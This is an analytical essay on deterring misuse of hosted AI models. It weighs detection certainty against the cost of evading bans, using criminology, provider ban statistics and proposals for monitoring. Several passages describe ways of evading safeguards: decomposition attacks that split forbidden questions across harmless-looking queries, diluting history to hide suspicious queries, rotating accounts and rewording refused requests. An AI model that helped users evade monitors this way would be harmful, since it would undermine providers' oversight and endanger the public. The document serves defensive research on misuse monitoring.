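# Certainty versus severity in deterring misuse of monitored AI models

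## How AI providers monitor use and punish misuse

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large AI models, and some customers use them for harmful purposes such as fraud, hacking and propaganda. The companies monitor for misuse, and when they find it they can refuse the request, warn the user or ban the account. They ban millions of accounts. But a banned user can often open another account, and misuse that goes undetected isn't punished. A provider with a limited enforcement budget therefore has to choose between catching more misuse and making bans harder to escape. It can also spend the money on safeguards that block harmful answers regardless of who asks. Few authors have framed the choice in exactly these terms, and much of the relevant evidence comes from criminology and older kinds of online platform.

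### What a provider can see

Most people use a model through a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude. Programmers and businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. Each API request carries a key, a secret code that ties it to an account. In both cases the model runs on computers that the provider controls, so the provider can scan, record and block requests and answers.

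None of this holds for a model that anyone can download. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware. The developer then receives none of the user's requests and has no account to close. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a case that involved both kinds of model. An operator used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media, and the model most often named in the code for the tool's analysis was a downloadable Llama model from Meta. OpenAI could read the debugging sessions but could not see whether, how or where the finished tool ran.

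Providers sometimes have only a partial view of how even their hosted models are used. Some business customers have had terms under which the provider keeps no record of their requests ("zero data retention"). On June 9, 2026, Anthropic changed those terms for its strongest models, with exceptions for some organisations. It already kept the conversations of ordinary consumers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a further arrangement now available to large firms with confidentiality duties, in which the records stay in the customer's own systems, Anthropic runs the automated detection, and no Anthropic employee reviews what it flags.

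### From flag to ban

AI providers first use software to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of the company's model, Claude, each prompted or trained to recognise one kind of violation. Several run at once during a conversation. The company also compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known child abuse material. If a classifier finds that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer.

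A flag can also count against the account. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* explains that rules and thresholds trigger automatic actions, while staff audit the automated systems and decide the edge cases.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. An influence operation, for example, might generate ten thousand friendly comments on news stories in invented voices, each harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore uses software to summarise each interaction and then analyse each account's summaries together. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity, compare their own data with outside reports and follow the forums where hackers trade advice. In the more serious cases, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts involved,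 and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. They may then share the findings with governments and other companies.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada. Human reviewers found that the case fell short of the threshold for a police referral, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company banned the account but did not refer the user to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Police allege that the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account only after the police published her name.

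OpenAI's software flagged the first account, and the company closed it after human review without alerting the police. The ban did not keep the user off the service. OpenAI has since promised to strengthen both its detection and its referral procedure. It is unknown whether an effective ban or a call to the police would have changed what happened in Tumbler Ridge.

### The penalties available

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reserves the right to warn users and to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, a date that Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced the month before. With the measures that providers can take outside the policy's own list, the options run roughly as follows, from the lightest to the heaviest:

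1. The model refuses the request, or the provider's software cuts the answer off.
2. The provider passes the request to a weaker model.
3. The provider warns the user, and may slow the account down or limit it.
4. The provider suspends the account.
5. The provider closes the account for good.
6. The provider demands identification, such as a passport, as the price of further access.
7. The provider refers the user to the police or another authority.
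8. The provider takes the user to court.

Blocking an answer or giving a worse one is hardly a penalty, since the user keeps everything else. Anthropic's policy states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. People with honest reasons, including security researchers, also run into blocks.

Warnings, suspensions and bans apply to the account. For some violations, OpenAI sends a warning, gives the user a chance to correct the problem, and closes the account permanently if it continues. The severity of a closure depends almost entirely on how hard the account is to replace. Anthropic's policy forbids evading a ban by opening a new account or using somebody else's, and it forbids letting a banned person use one's own. It also forbids unauthorised resale. But the usual penalty for breaking these rules is another ban, and the user has already got round one.

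A demand for identification is hard to rank, so its place in the list is approximate. It is a nuisance to a customer with nothing to hide, but a fraudster may find it worse than losing the account because it ties the next offence to a name.

Only the last two measures affect the user outside the service, and providers use them far less often than bans. The main routine exception is child abuse material, which Anthropic has committed to reporting. In the first half of 2026 the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, and 12,614 of them came from matching known images. For most other kinds of misuse, providers have to judge whether to make a referral, as OpenAI had to in June 2025.

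### Certainty, severity and celerity

Criminologists describe a penalty by three properties. Certainty is the probability that an act of misuse is detected and leads to a penalty. Severity is how bad the penalty is for the person who receives it. Celerity is how soon the penalty follows the act. A fourth quantity, perceived certainty, is a would-be misuser's own estimate of certainty, which can be much higher or lower than the actual probability.

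In the simplest model of a calculating offender, the expected cost of an offence is the certainty of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose that a spammer loses $100 when the provider bans an account (the price of a new account, a new phone number and some hours of work) and that the provider catches one spam account in ten. The expected cost is $10 per account. Catching two in ten would raise it to $20, and so would keeping detection the same and raising the loss to $200. In this model the two changes deter equally, so the provider should choose whichever is cheaper.

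A spammer acts on the perceived certainty of punishment, so better detection does not deter him unless he notices it. If the ban arrives after he has sent his messages, he loses only the future use of an account he may no longer need. The provider also cannot set the severity of a ban the way a court sets a fine, because most of that severity comes from the re-entry cost, meaning the money, time and risk it takes to regain equivalent access. If a banned user can easily get a replacement account, even a ban that the terms of service describe as permanent is a minor penalty.

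A provider can reduce misuse by deterrence, incapacitation or direct blocking. For example, a man might want a model to write emails that look as if they came from a bank, so that he can trick pensioners out of their savings. He is deterred if he has heard that the provider catches people who do this and decides not to try for fear of the penalty. He is incapacitated if he tries and the provider bans him with no way back in, because he is still willing but lacks the means. If he keeps his account and has no fear of losing it, but the model refuses to write the emails or a classifier stops them before they reach him, the provider has blocked the misuse directly without punishing him.

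Deterrence works only if users believe they will be caught. Incapacitation works only if banned users have difficulty getting back in, but it is just as effective against people who never considered the risk. Blocking requires neither condition, but the classifier must recognise the request, and users can easily reword a refused request and try again. Blocking therefore often depends on bans, because closing an account limits the number of attempts.

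### What the ban counts can and cannot tell

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026 it reported 11.4 million for January to June, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 63,000 bans a day, so software must be making nearly all of the decisions.

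The series does not measure certainty, because a detection rate also depends on how many accounts broke the rules. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in those six months would mean that it caught 95% of violators if 12 million accounts had broken the rules, but only about 11% if 100 million had. Nobody knows the total, because the company has no record of the misuse it fails to detect.

The numerator is also flawed, because a ban need not involve harmful use. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three kinds of reason for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, violations of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. A student in an unsupported country who wanted help with an essay may therefore be counted the same way as a ransomware author. Anthropic's pages with the half-yearly counts do not break them down by reason, and their description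 of the grounds has changed. Both 2025 pages mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the two from 2026 add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Perhaps only the wording changed, but the later figures may include kinds of bans that the earlier ones left out, in which case the figures behind the eightfold rise are not directly comparable.

The number of banned accounts can also far exceed the number of misusers, because an operator who automates sign-ups, or a reseller who sells access through its own accounts, may hold thousands at a time. If the provider closes them all and then closes their replacements, the count rises twice even though the number of misusers hasn't changed. A very large total could mean that bans are easy to escape, that detection has improved a great deal, or that misuse has grown along with the number of customers.

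Ban counts don't show how well enforcement deters misuse, because someone who decides not to misuse a model for fear of a ban appears in no statistic. Bans fell by more than a third between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Deterrence, weaker detection, or one large operator going elsewhere could have caused the drop, and each would produce the same figures. Separating these explanations would require an independent estimate of how much misuse there was, or a change in enforcement that affected only some users.

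In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a second kind of figure in the filing that American companies must make before selling shares to the public. It estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Because the estimate measures revenue, one busy account can affect it more than a thousand idle ones. It also partly reflects the celerity of enforcement, since it covers what those customers paid for before Anthropic limited or ended their access. Undetected misuse is still a blind spot, and Anthropic warned that the estimate might change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed. It also warned that some users may return through replacement accounts.

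### Who the misusers are

People who misuse AI models range from beginners to intelligence services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware sellers, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. One espionage operator, whose work was consistent with Russian state activity, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine, and used AI agents that automatically rebuilt the malware whenever a security product detected it. A network of fake dating apps defrauded its users. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters ran attacks for about three weeks on an AI API key they had stolen from another company, so the account belonged to a victim. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they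 are not typical misuse.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers, covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional formulas multiply such elements, but the researchers added them so that a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would still register as a risk.

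Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds of them, 560 accounts, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a breached network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

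Users' technical skill was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to the companion summary, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The one account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign, and it used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk users did. It stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack with little human input. A provider therefore cannot safely limit enforcement to users who look like professionals.

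The 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail for the researchers to analyse. In the second half of 2025 alone, the company banned more than 1,700 times as many accounts, on all grounds. Users who spread their work over many accounts, or who did the incriminating part on a downloaded model, would be less likely to enter such a sample, and the most careful ones may be missing altogether. Like the rise in bans, the rise in risk scores may partly reflect better detection. Guru and colleagues accept this, though they also saw more users asking for help inside networks those users had already entered. Their study is good evidence that novices and state operators both misuse the same commercial model, but it cannot establish the proportion of each among misusers who haven't been caught.

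## The case for catching more misuse

Guru and colleagues could study only the accounts that Anthropic had caught. One view is that a provider should put its next unit of effort into catching more of the users missing from such samples, even if each ban stays as easy to escape as before. Most of the evidence for this view comes from criminology. Criminologists have repeatedly found that crime falls when offenders are more likely to be caught, while the evidence that harsher penalties reduce crime is much less consistent. They were studying police and prisons, so applying their findings to AI accounts is an inference. A separate argument, originally made about AI, is that a harmful project usually takes many requests, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice.

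### Being caught and being punished

In the eighteenth century the philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one. In *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, finds that modern research generally supports him. But before an offender is punished, the police must catch him, a prosecutor must charge him, a court must convict him and a judge must sentence him. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of these steps, and almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first. Nagin therefore attributes the effect to the certainty of apprehension. The US National Institute of Justice's summary of his work, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to the deterrent effect.

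AI enforcement has a similar chain of steps, from the first flag to the ban. The step closest to an arrest is when users learn that the provider has caught them. On that reading, the criminology supports finding more violators and visibly acting against them. It doesn't particularly support referring a larger share of banned users to the police.

Other reviewers reach a similar ranking. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) surveyed two decades of research by economists and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legitimate jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. They described the overall evidence for deterrence as mixed. In a review for the research company NSI (2024), the psychologist Tom Tyler ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

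Economic theory had pointed the other way. The standard model of crime comes from the economist Gary Becker, and Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out a simple version. A person commits a crime if

p × U(caught) + (1 − p) × U(not caught) > U(no crime)

where p is the probability of punishment and U is how well off the person would be in each case. Now compare a one-in-two chance of two years in prison with a one-in-ten chance of ten years. Both average one year per crime. But someone who dislikes gambles, because each further year hurts more than the last, will fear the ten-year sentence more. Catching one offender in ten also needs fewer police than catching half of them. Becker concluded that the best policy was to catch few offenders and punish them heavily. Applied to AI, his reasoning would favour rare bans that are very costly to escape. The case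 for certainty rests on evidence that real offenders don't respond in this way.

### What happens when policing changes

Durlauf and Nagin explain that the earliest statistical studies, from the 1960s and 1970s, had serious flaws. These studies compared American states, measuring certainty as prison admissions per reported crime and severity as the typical time served. They found less crime in states with higher certainty, but no systematic relation between crime and severity. However, the number of reported crimes was both the numerator of the crime rate (crimes per head) and the denominator of certainty (admissions per crime). A state that recorded too many crimes would therefore appear to have both more crime and less certain punishment, even if punishment deterred nobody. Crime also affects punishment, and the early studies could not separate this effect from the effect of punishment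 on crime.

Later researchers looked for sudden changes in policing that were not caused by the crime rate. In September 1944, German forces occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force, and robbery and other street crimes rose sharply. After riots in Cincinnati in 2001, police made fewer arrests for minor offences, and crime rose substantially. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the US national terrorism alert rose from yellow to orange four times. Police presence around the National Mall in Washington reportedly rose by half during the high alerts, and crime there fell.

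Chalfin and McCrary estimated the relationship between police numbers and crime using data from medium-sized and large American cities between 1960 and 2010. They argued that poor counts of police officers were the main obstacle to measuring it, and corrected for the errors. They estimated an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that 10% more police went with about 5% less crime, when each crime is weighted by its cost. The effect was larger for violent crime than for property crime.

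Police can also choose where to patrol to raise the risk of being caught. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in such "hot spots", roughly doubling patrols in some and leaving others as they were. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. In a later review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven found significant reductions in crime, and none found that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

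This evidence is good by the standards of social science, because some of it comes from experiments and much of the rest from events that nobody planned as crime policy. But when the Danish police disappeared, fraud rose less than robbery, and most AI misuse is more like fraud. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops a crime before it begins. He finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. Faster responses to emergency calls do not produce more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left.

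Users mostly can't see an AI provider's monitoring. A classifier that silently flags an account for later review is more like a detective than an officer on the corner. A warning in the middle of a conversation is closer to the officer, and may deter more because users see it.

### What happens when sentences get longer

Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and their results range from no effect to a large one. Three found little or no deterrence. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme called Project Exile sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests in Richmond, and the city's gun homicides with those of similar cities, and found no apparent deterrent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary examined the records of young offenders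 in Florida, where the threatened punishment rises sharply at 18, and found that offending barely changed at that age. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men and found that those who reached the age of adult jurisdiction estimated their chance of jail for stealing a car as 5.2 percentage points higher, but she found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

California's "three strikes" law had a moderate deterrent effect. Under the law, people already convicted of two serious or violent felonies face 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who were tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser crime. Arrests were about 20% lower in the first group. Even so, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the value of preventing those crimes.

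In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short jail term persuaded many people to pay. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. He concludes that severity has diminishing returns, so a short sentence deters more than none, but lengthening an already long one adds little. There is less evidence about short sentences than long ones. Nagin's earlier *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, lists the effect of shorter prison sentences among the priorities for research.

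At least one study found a strong response to severity. Italy released prisoners early and suspended the rest of their sentences, which they would have to serve if they offended again. In a review for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, David Roodman reports that each 10% increase in the suspended sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer new convictions. That is an elasticity of −0.74, larger than Chalfin and McCrary's estimate for police, though the two measure different things. But the prisoners with shorter suspended sentences had spent longer in overcrowded prisons, and Roodman suggests that this experience may explain the result by making them more likely to reoffend.

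Durlauf and Nagin proposed shortening prison sentences and spending the savings on police, though they called their conclusions tentative. The equivalent for an AI company would be to spend less on making bans hard to evade and more on finding violators. The comparison is weakest here, because the studies that found little benefit in severity mostly concern penalties measured in years of a person's life, whereas a ban may cost $100 to evade. A ban lies near the mild end of Nagin's curve, where extra severity may still deter. Research on long sentences can't show that raising the cost of evading a ban from $100 to $1,000 would be a waste.

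### Why certainty might matter more

Researchers have proposed several reasons why offenders respond more to the risk of being caught than to the penalty, and some apply to AI misuse better than others.

One reason to favor catching more misuse over punishing it more harshly is that many people discount the future heavily. Consider a man for whom each year matters half as much as the year before. If his first year in prison causes him one unit of misery, two years cause 1.5 and ten years just under 2. Doubling his sentence from ten years to twenty therefore adds almost no misery, while doubling his risk of being caught doubles the misery he can expect. By the same logic, he would hardly distinguish a two-year suspension from a permanent ban if both would outlast his plans. But discounting does little to weaken the deterrent effect of making re-entry harder or more expensive, because a banned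 user faces that obstacle as soon as he wants to return.

Another explanation is that someone who is arrested can lose his job, his friends or the respect of his family, whatever the court later decides. These informal losses depend on being caught and hardly at all on the length of the sentence. Nagin notes that they may far exceed the official penalty. A fraudster using a false name loses none of this when a provider closes his account, but an employee who misuses his company's account could lose a great deal if the provider told his employer.

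People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of the literature on the science blog Mapping Ignorance, reports Durlauf and Nagin's suggestion that this could explain strong reactions to hot-spot policing. If offenders think they have almost no chance of being caught, a small increase in the perceived risk could have a large effect. This would favour detection wherever misusers currently feel safe.

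### A hundred chances to be caught

The argument specific to AI does not depend on this psychology. It appears in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris wrote when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models. They asked how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse if users can always find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. They proposed accepting unreliable monitors and relying on the number of requests.

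Their main example is a small group without top experts that wants help building a biological weapon. They assume the group would need hours of advice over hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. The company would remove the dangerous biology from its ordinary model and offer a second model, trained on that material, through a separate service at perhaps five times the price. Customers would have to submit identification, such as a passport. Several automated monitors would check the traffic, and some would receive only part of the text or a paraphrase of it, so that one trick would be unlikely to fool them all. Human experts would then read the most suspicious queries. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user, refer him to the FBI and consider suing.

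Suppose that the experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and that a skilled attacker's harmful query has just a 5% chance of being among them. He gets away with one query with probability 0.95. If he needs 100 and each detection is independent of the others, he gets away with all of them with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance that the company catches at least one is

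1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

On average, the first detection would come at the 20th query, with four fifths of the work still to do. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Chance of catching each query | 10 queries needed | 30 queries needed | 100 queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Small improvements in monitoring compound over a long project. Raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% per query would cut the chance of finishing 100 queries unnoticed from about one in 170 to about one in 38,000. This is the best argument for spending additional money on detection, and it relies on incapacitation (stopping misusers by cutting off their access) rather than on fear of a ban.

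Even at a 0.6% escape rate, 200 separate attempts would produce about one success. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore suggest a rule requiring the company to either close the service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

Cybercrime differs because thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt and Shlegeris roughly estimate that a company that wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might have to keep harmful queries below 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. Each query matters less, so the monitoring can be less reliable. But the company can't confine hacking skills to a separate service, and it may be unable to demand passports from everyone who uses its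 main product. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that bans might then be ineffective. They propose that the company estimate the total damage and start checking identities if the estimate passes a threshold.

The 99.4% figure depends on three premises, the first of which is that the project needs many queries. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that a model might instead help by giving a few very good answers, so that between one and 30 queries could be dangerous. They doubt that such help would matter much for biological weapons, but say that disagreement on this point could be decisive. The premise looks reasonable for hacking, since even the least skilled users in Anthropic's sample used about 16 techniques each, but it fails for a fraudster who needs only one convincing letter.

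The detections must also be roughly independent. If half of all attackers wrote in a way that the monitors never caught, and the monitors caught 10% of the other half's queries, the average detection rate would still be 5% per query. But about half of the attackers would finish their projects, compared with 0.6% if detections were independent. Using several different monitors is meant to prevent this. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would test the scheme by asking biology and AI experts to get some 50 varied bioterrorism queries past it. The scheme would fail if the experts could do so without a very high probability of being caught.

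Finally, a detection must end the project, and the count starts again if the user returns under another name. Greenblatt and Shlegeris rely on passports and prosecution to prevent that. Their calculation shows how much weak detection can achieve, but their proposal also includes severe penalties.

### Watching the user across requests

An attacker who weighs the risk of being caught will try to make each query look innocent. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had prepared by asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* to argue that monitors which judge one request at a time will miss much real misuse.

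To test this, they needed questions that a guarded model would refuse and a weak, unguarded one could not answer. They had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 candidates and filtered them down to 50 on biology, plus some on cybersecurity. They then tried a "decomposition attack", in which a weak downloadable model splits the forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, puts each one to the strong model and assembles an answer from the replies. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. The best version of the attack raised that to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of correct answers rose from 3% to 46%.

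The split-up questions were hard to detect individually. Brown and colleagues scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a small model that Meta built to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of the attack raised its score on the split-up questions to 0.76.

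They then tried judging the user's whole history. Looking at only the most recent queries worked until the attacker added enough harmless ones to push the incriminating ones out of view. A better method kept up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from each user's history, however old, and gave them together to a second model to judge. With the retrained Llama Guard as the judge, the score improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The method needs little storage and only one extra call to a model.

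That is a real gain, but every detector in the study could still raise many false alarms when users diluted their harmful queries with harmless ones. Even the harmless simulated users asked about dangerous subjects, because their queries came from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. Attackers are harder to distinguish from these users than from people asking about everyday subjects, so the scores may understate how well such a monitor could do with ordinary traffic. But they don't measure how many attackers the monitor would catch if it could flag only one query in a thousand, as in the 99.4% calculation.

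Tracking users also requires the provider to know which queries come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume the provider knows this, but acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between accounts. They suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make the method more useful, so better detection may depend on making accounts harder to replace.

### What limits detection

Running a second large model over every step of a conversation is slow and expensive, but researchers are developing cheaper methods. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained it on more than a million labelled excerpts from the work of AI agents. It caught 93.1% of the harmful excerpts in their test, while a separate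 language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the classifier on one additional graphics processor slowed the main model's output by only 0.6%. The excerpts came from automated attacks and outside suppliers, so real misusers may be harder to catch.

The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Alfano and colleagues set their detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Suppose that a provider handles a million sessions, of which a thousand are harmful, and that its monitor catches 93% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 51,000 flags, 930 of them for harmful sessions. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about a thousand, but the monitor would also miss more harmful sessions.

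Published detection rates therefore mean little without the rate of false alarms. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), three set-ups of small safety models caught 69%, 83% and 90% of split-up misuse, but they could flag up to 10% of harmless cases. They scored between 27% and 46% on a stricter measure that counted only alarms within a set stretch of the exchange. Greenblatt and Shlegeris plan for much less review, with 0.1% of queries reviewed in their biology example and perhaps 0.01% for cybercrime on the main service. To limit the cost of even that much review, they would have a cheap monitor read everything and reserve the expensive ones for suspicious queries and a random sample.

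Some limits come from contracts. If a provider has agreed to keep no record of a customer's requests, it can still scan each one as it passes, but it can't compare today's with last month's. Brown and colleagues' method would not work because it depends on storing old queries. A provider could keep a running suspicion score and delete the text, but a reviewer would then have no text to check. Anthropic's new retention terms reduce this difficulty for its strongest models.

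Developers also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Depending on the contract, the cloud company may hold the logs and the customer's name, in which case the developer has to rely on the cloud company's monitoring. A misuser could use both the developer's own service and a cloud company's, and neither company would see the whole pattern unless they shared records.

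Even on the developer's own service, an account may not correspond to one person. A business that builds a chatbot on a model may send requests from thousands of customers through one key. If the provider treats them all as one user, a misuser's queries will be diluted by the other customers' queries even if he does nothing to hide them, and banning the account would cut off everyone else. Stolen keys, like the one in the ShinyHunters case, cause a similar problem because the thief's requests can be mixed with those of the victim's staff.

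## The case for making bans costlier to escape

Even a perfect monitor achieves little if the user it catches can open a new account for a few dollars. A provider could therefore leave detection as it is and focus next on making it harder for the users it already catches to return. The theory behind this view comes from economists' work on fines and prison, so applying it to account bans is again an inference. AI companies act on parts of this view when they demand passports or sue resellers, though they present these measures as additions to better detection.

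### Why heavy penalties look cheap

Gary Becker's case for catching few offenders and punishing them heavily depends on the relative costs of catching and punishing. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) measured police and court activity roughly by the number of offences that end in a conviction. If people commit a million offences a year, raising the probability of conviction from 10% to 20% means paying for another 100,000 convictions. In 1965, the United States spent more than $3 billion on police, prosecution and courts, and spending on seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence. Raising a fine costs the government very little by comparison, because the offender pays it. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, a government that catches half as many people and doubles the fine will deter just as much crime for less money.

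As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, society loses both from crime and from the cost of fighting it. Becker therefore sought the amount of crime that minimizes the total loss, rather than trying to eliminate crime however much that costs. A government reaches that amount by choosing the punishment and the probability of conviction together.

An AI provider's costs differ in a similar way. Its reviewers have more to read when the monitor flags more sessions, but it can check a customer's passport just once, however many requests the customer sends. Most of the expense of getting round the check falls on the banned user, much as a fine falls on the offender. Unlike a fine, though, the check also burdens honest people if the provider asks everyone for a passport.

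Becker knew that people with experience of the courts thought certainty mattered more than severity. His model could fit that view if offenders liked risk, since people who like risk respond more to the odds of punishment than to its size. Later researchers who found larger effects for certainty concluded that criminals do like risk. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* disputes this, arguing that the researchers' statistical models may have produced the difference. The paper quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. The average sentence is under four days either way. But the paper's criticism applies to statistical comparisons of crime rates, and the best evidence for certainty comes from experiments like the one in Minneapolis, which don't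 rely on those models.

### When the penalty is close to nothing

A stronger argument is that if the expected penalty is certainty times severity, certainty has no effect without some severity. The social theorist Ernest van den Haag wrote in 1975 that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other". He also thought that people had drawn the wrong lesson from Beccaria. Eighteenth-century penalties were extremely severe and, perhaps for that reason, courts applied them haphazardly, so reformers asked for more certainty. Account bans have the opposite problem, because providers impose millions of them but each may barely inconvenience the user.

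Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, used van den Haag's point to criticise research that had found no effect of severity. If police make arrests for 40% of offences, courts convict half of the people arrested, and a convicted offender serves ten years, a prospective criminal can expect an average of two years in prison per offence (0.4 × 0.5 × 10). If sentences fell to zero, so would the expected penalty, whatever the police did. Many researchers had instead added the effects of arrest, conviction and sentence, as though each worked separately. Mendes and McDonald collected 39 analyses from 33 studies. Of the 15 analyses that added the effects, 12 found that severity had no effect. Of the 24 that multiplied them, 15 found that it had one.

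Mendes and McDonald then re-examined crime figures for about 30 American states in 1970, which other researchers had used to argue that the length of sentences made no difference. Robbery, burglary and larceny were all rarer in states where the expected penalty, which combines all the factors, was higher. But a combined figure can't show which factor was responsible, and it could be correlated with crime even if only arrests mattered. When they let each factor have its own effect, longer sentences went with less robbery and burglary, but not with less larceny. Their comparison also has the same weakness as the early studies of American states, because crime rates can affect punishment too. The better-designed studies that Nagin singled out mostly found little benefit in longer sentences.

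Those studies don't change the basic arithmetic, because none of them concerned a penalty near zero. If replacing an account costs $10, each additional percentage point of detection adds 10 cents to the expected penalty for an act of misuse. If it costs $1,000, each point adds $10. For a user who calculates this way, the higher replacement cost would make every later improvement in monitoring a hundred times as strong a deterrent. The higher cost also depends on detection for its effect, since a $1,000 penalty won't deter users who don't expect to be banned.

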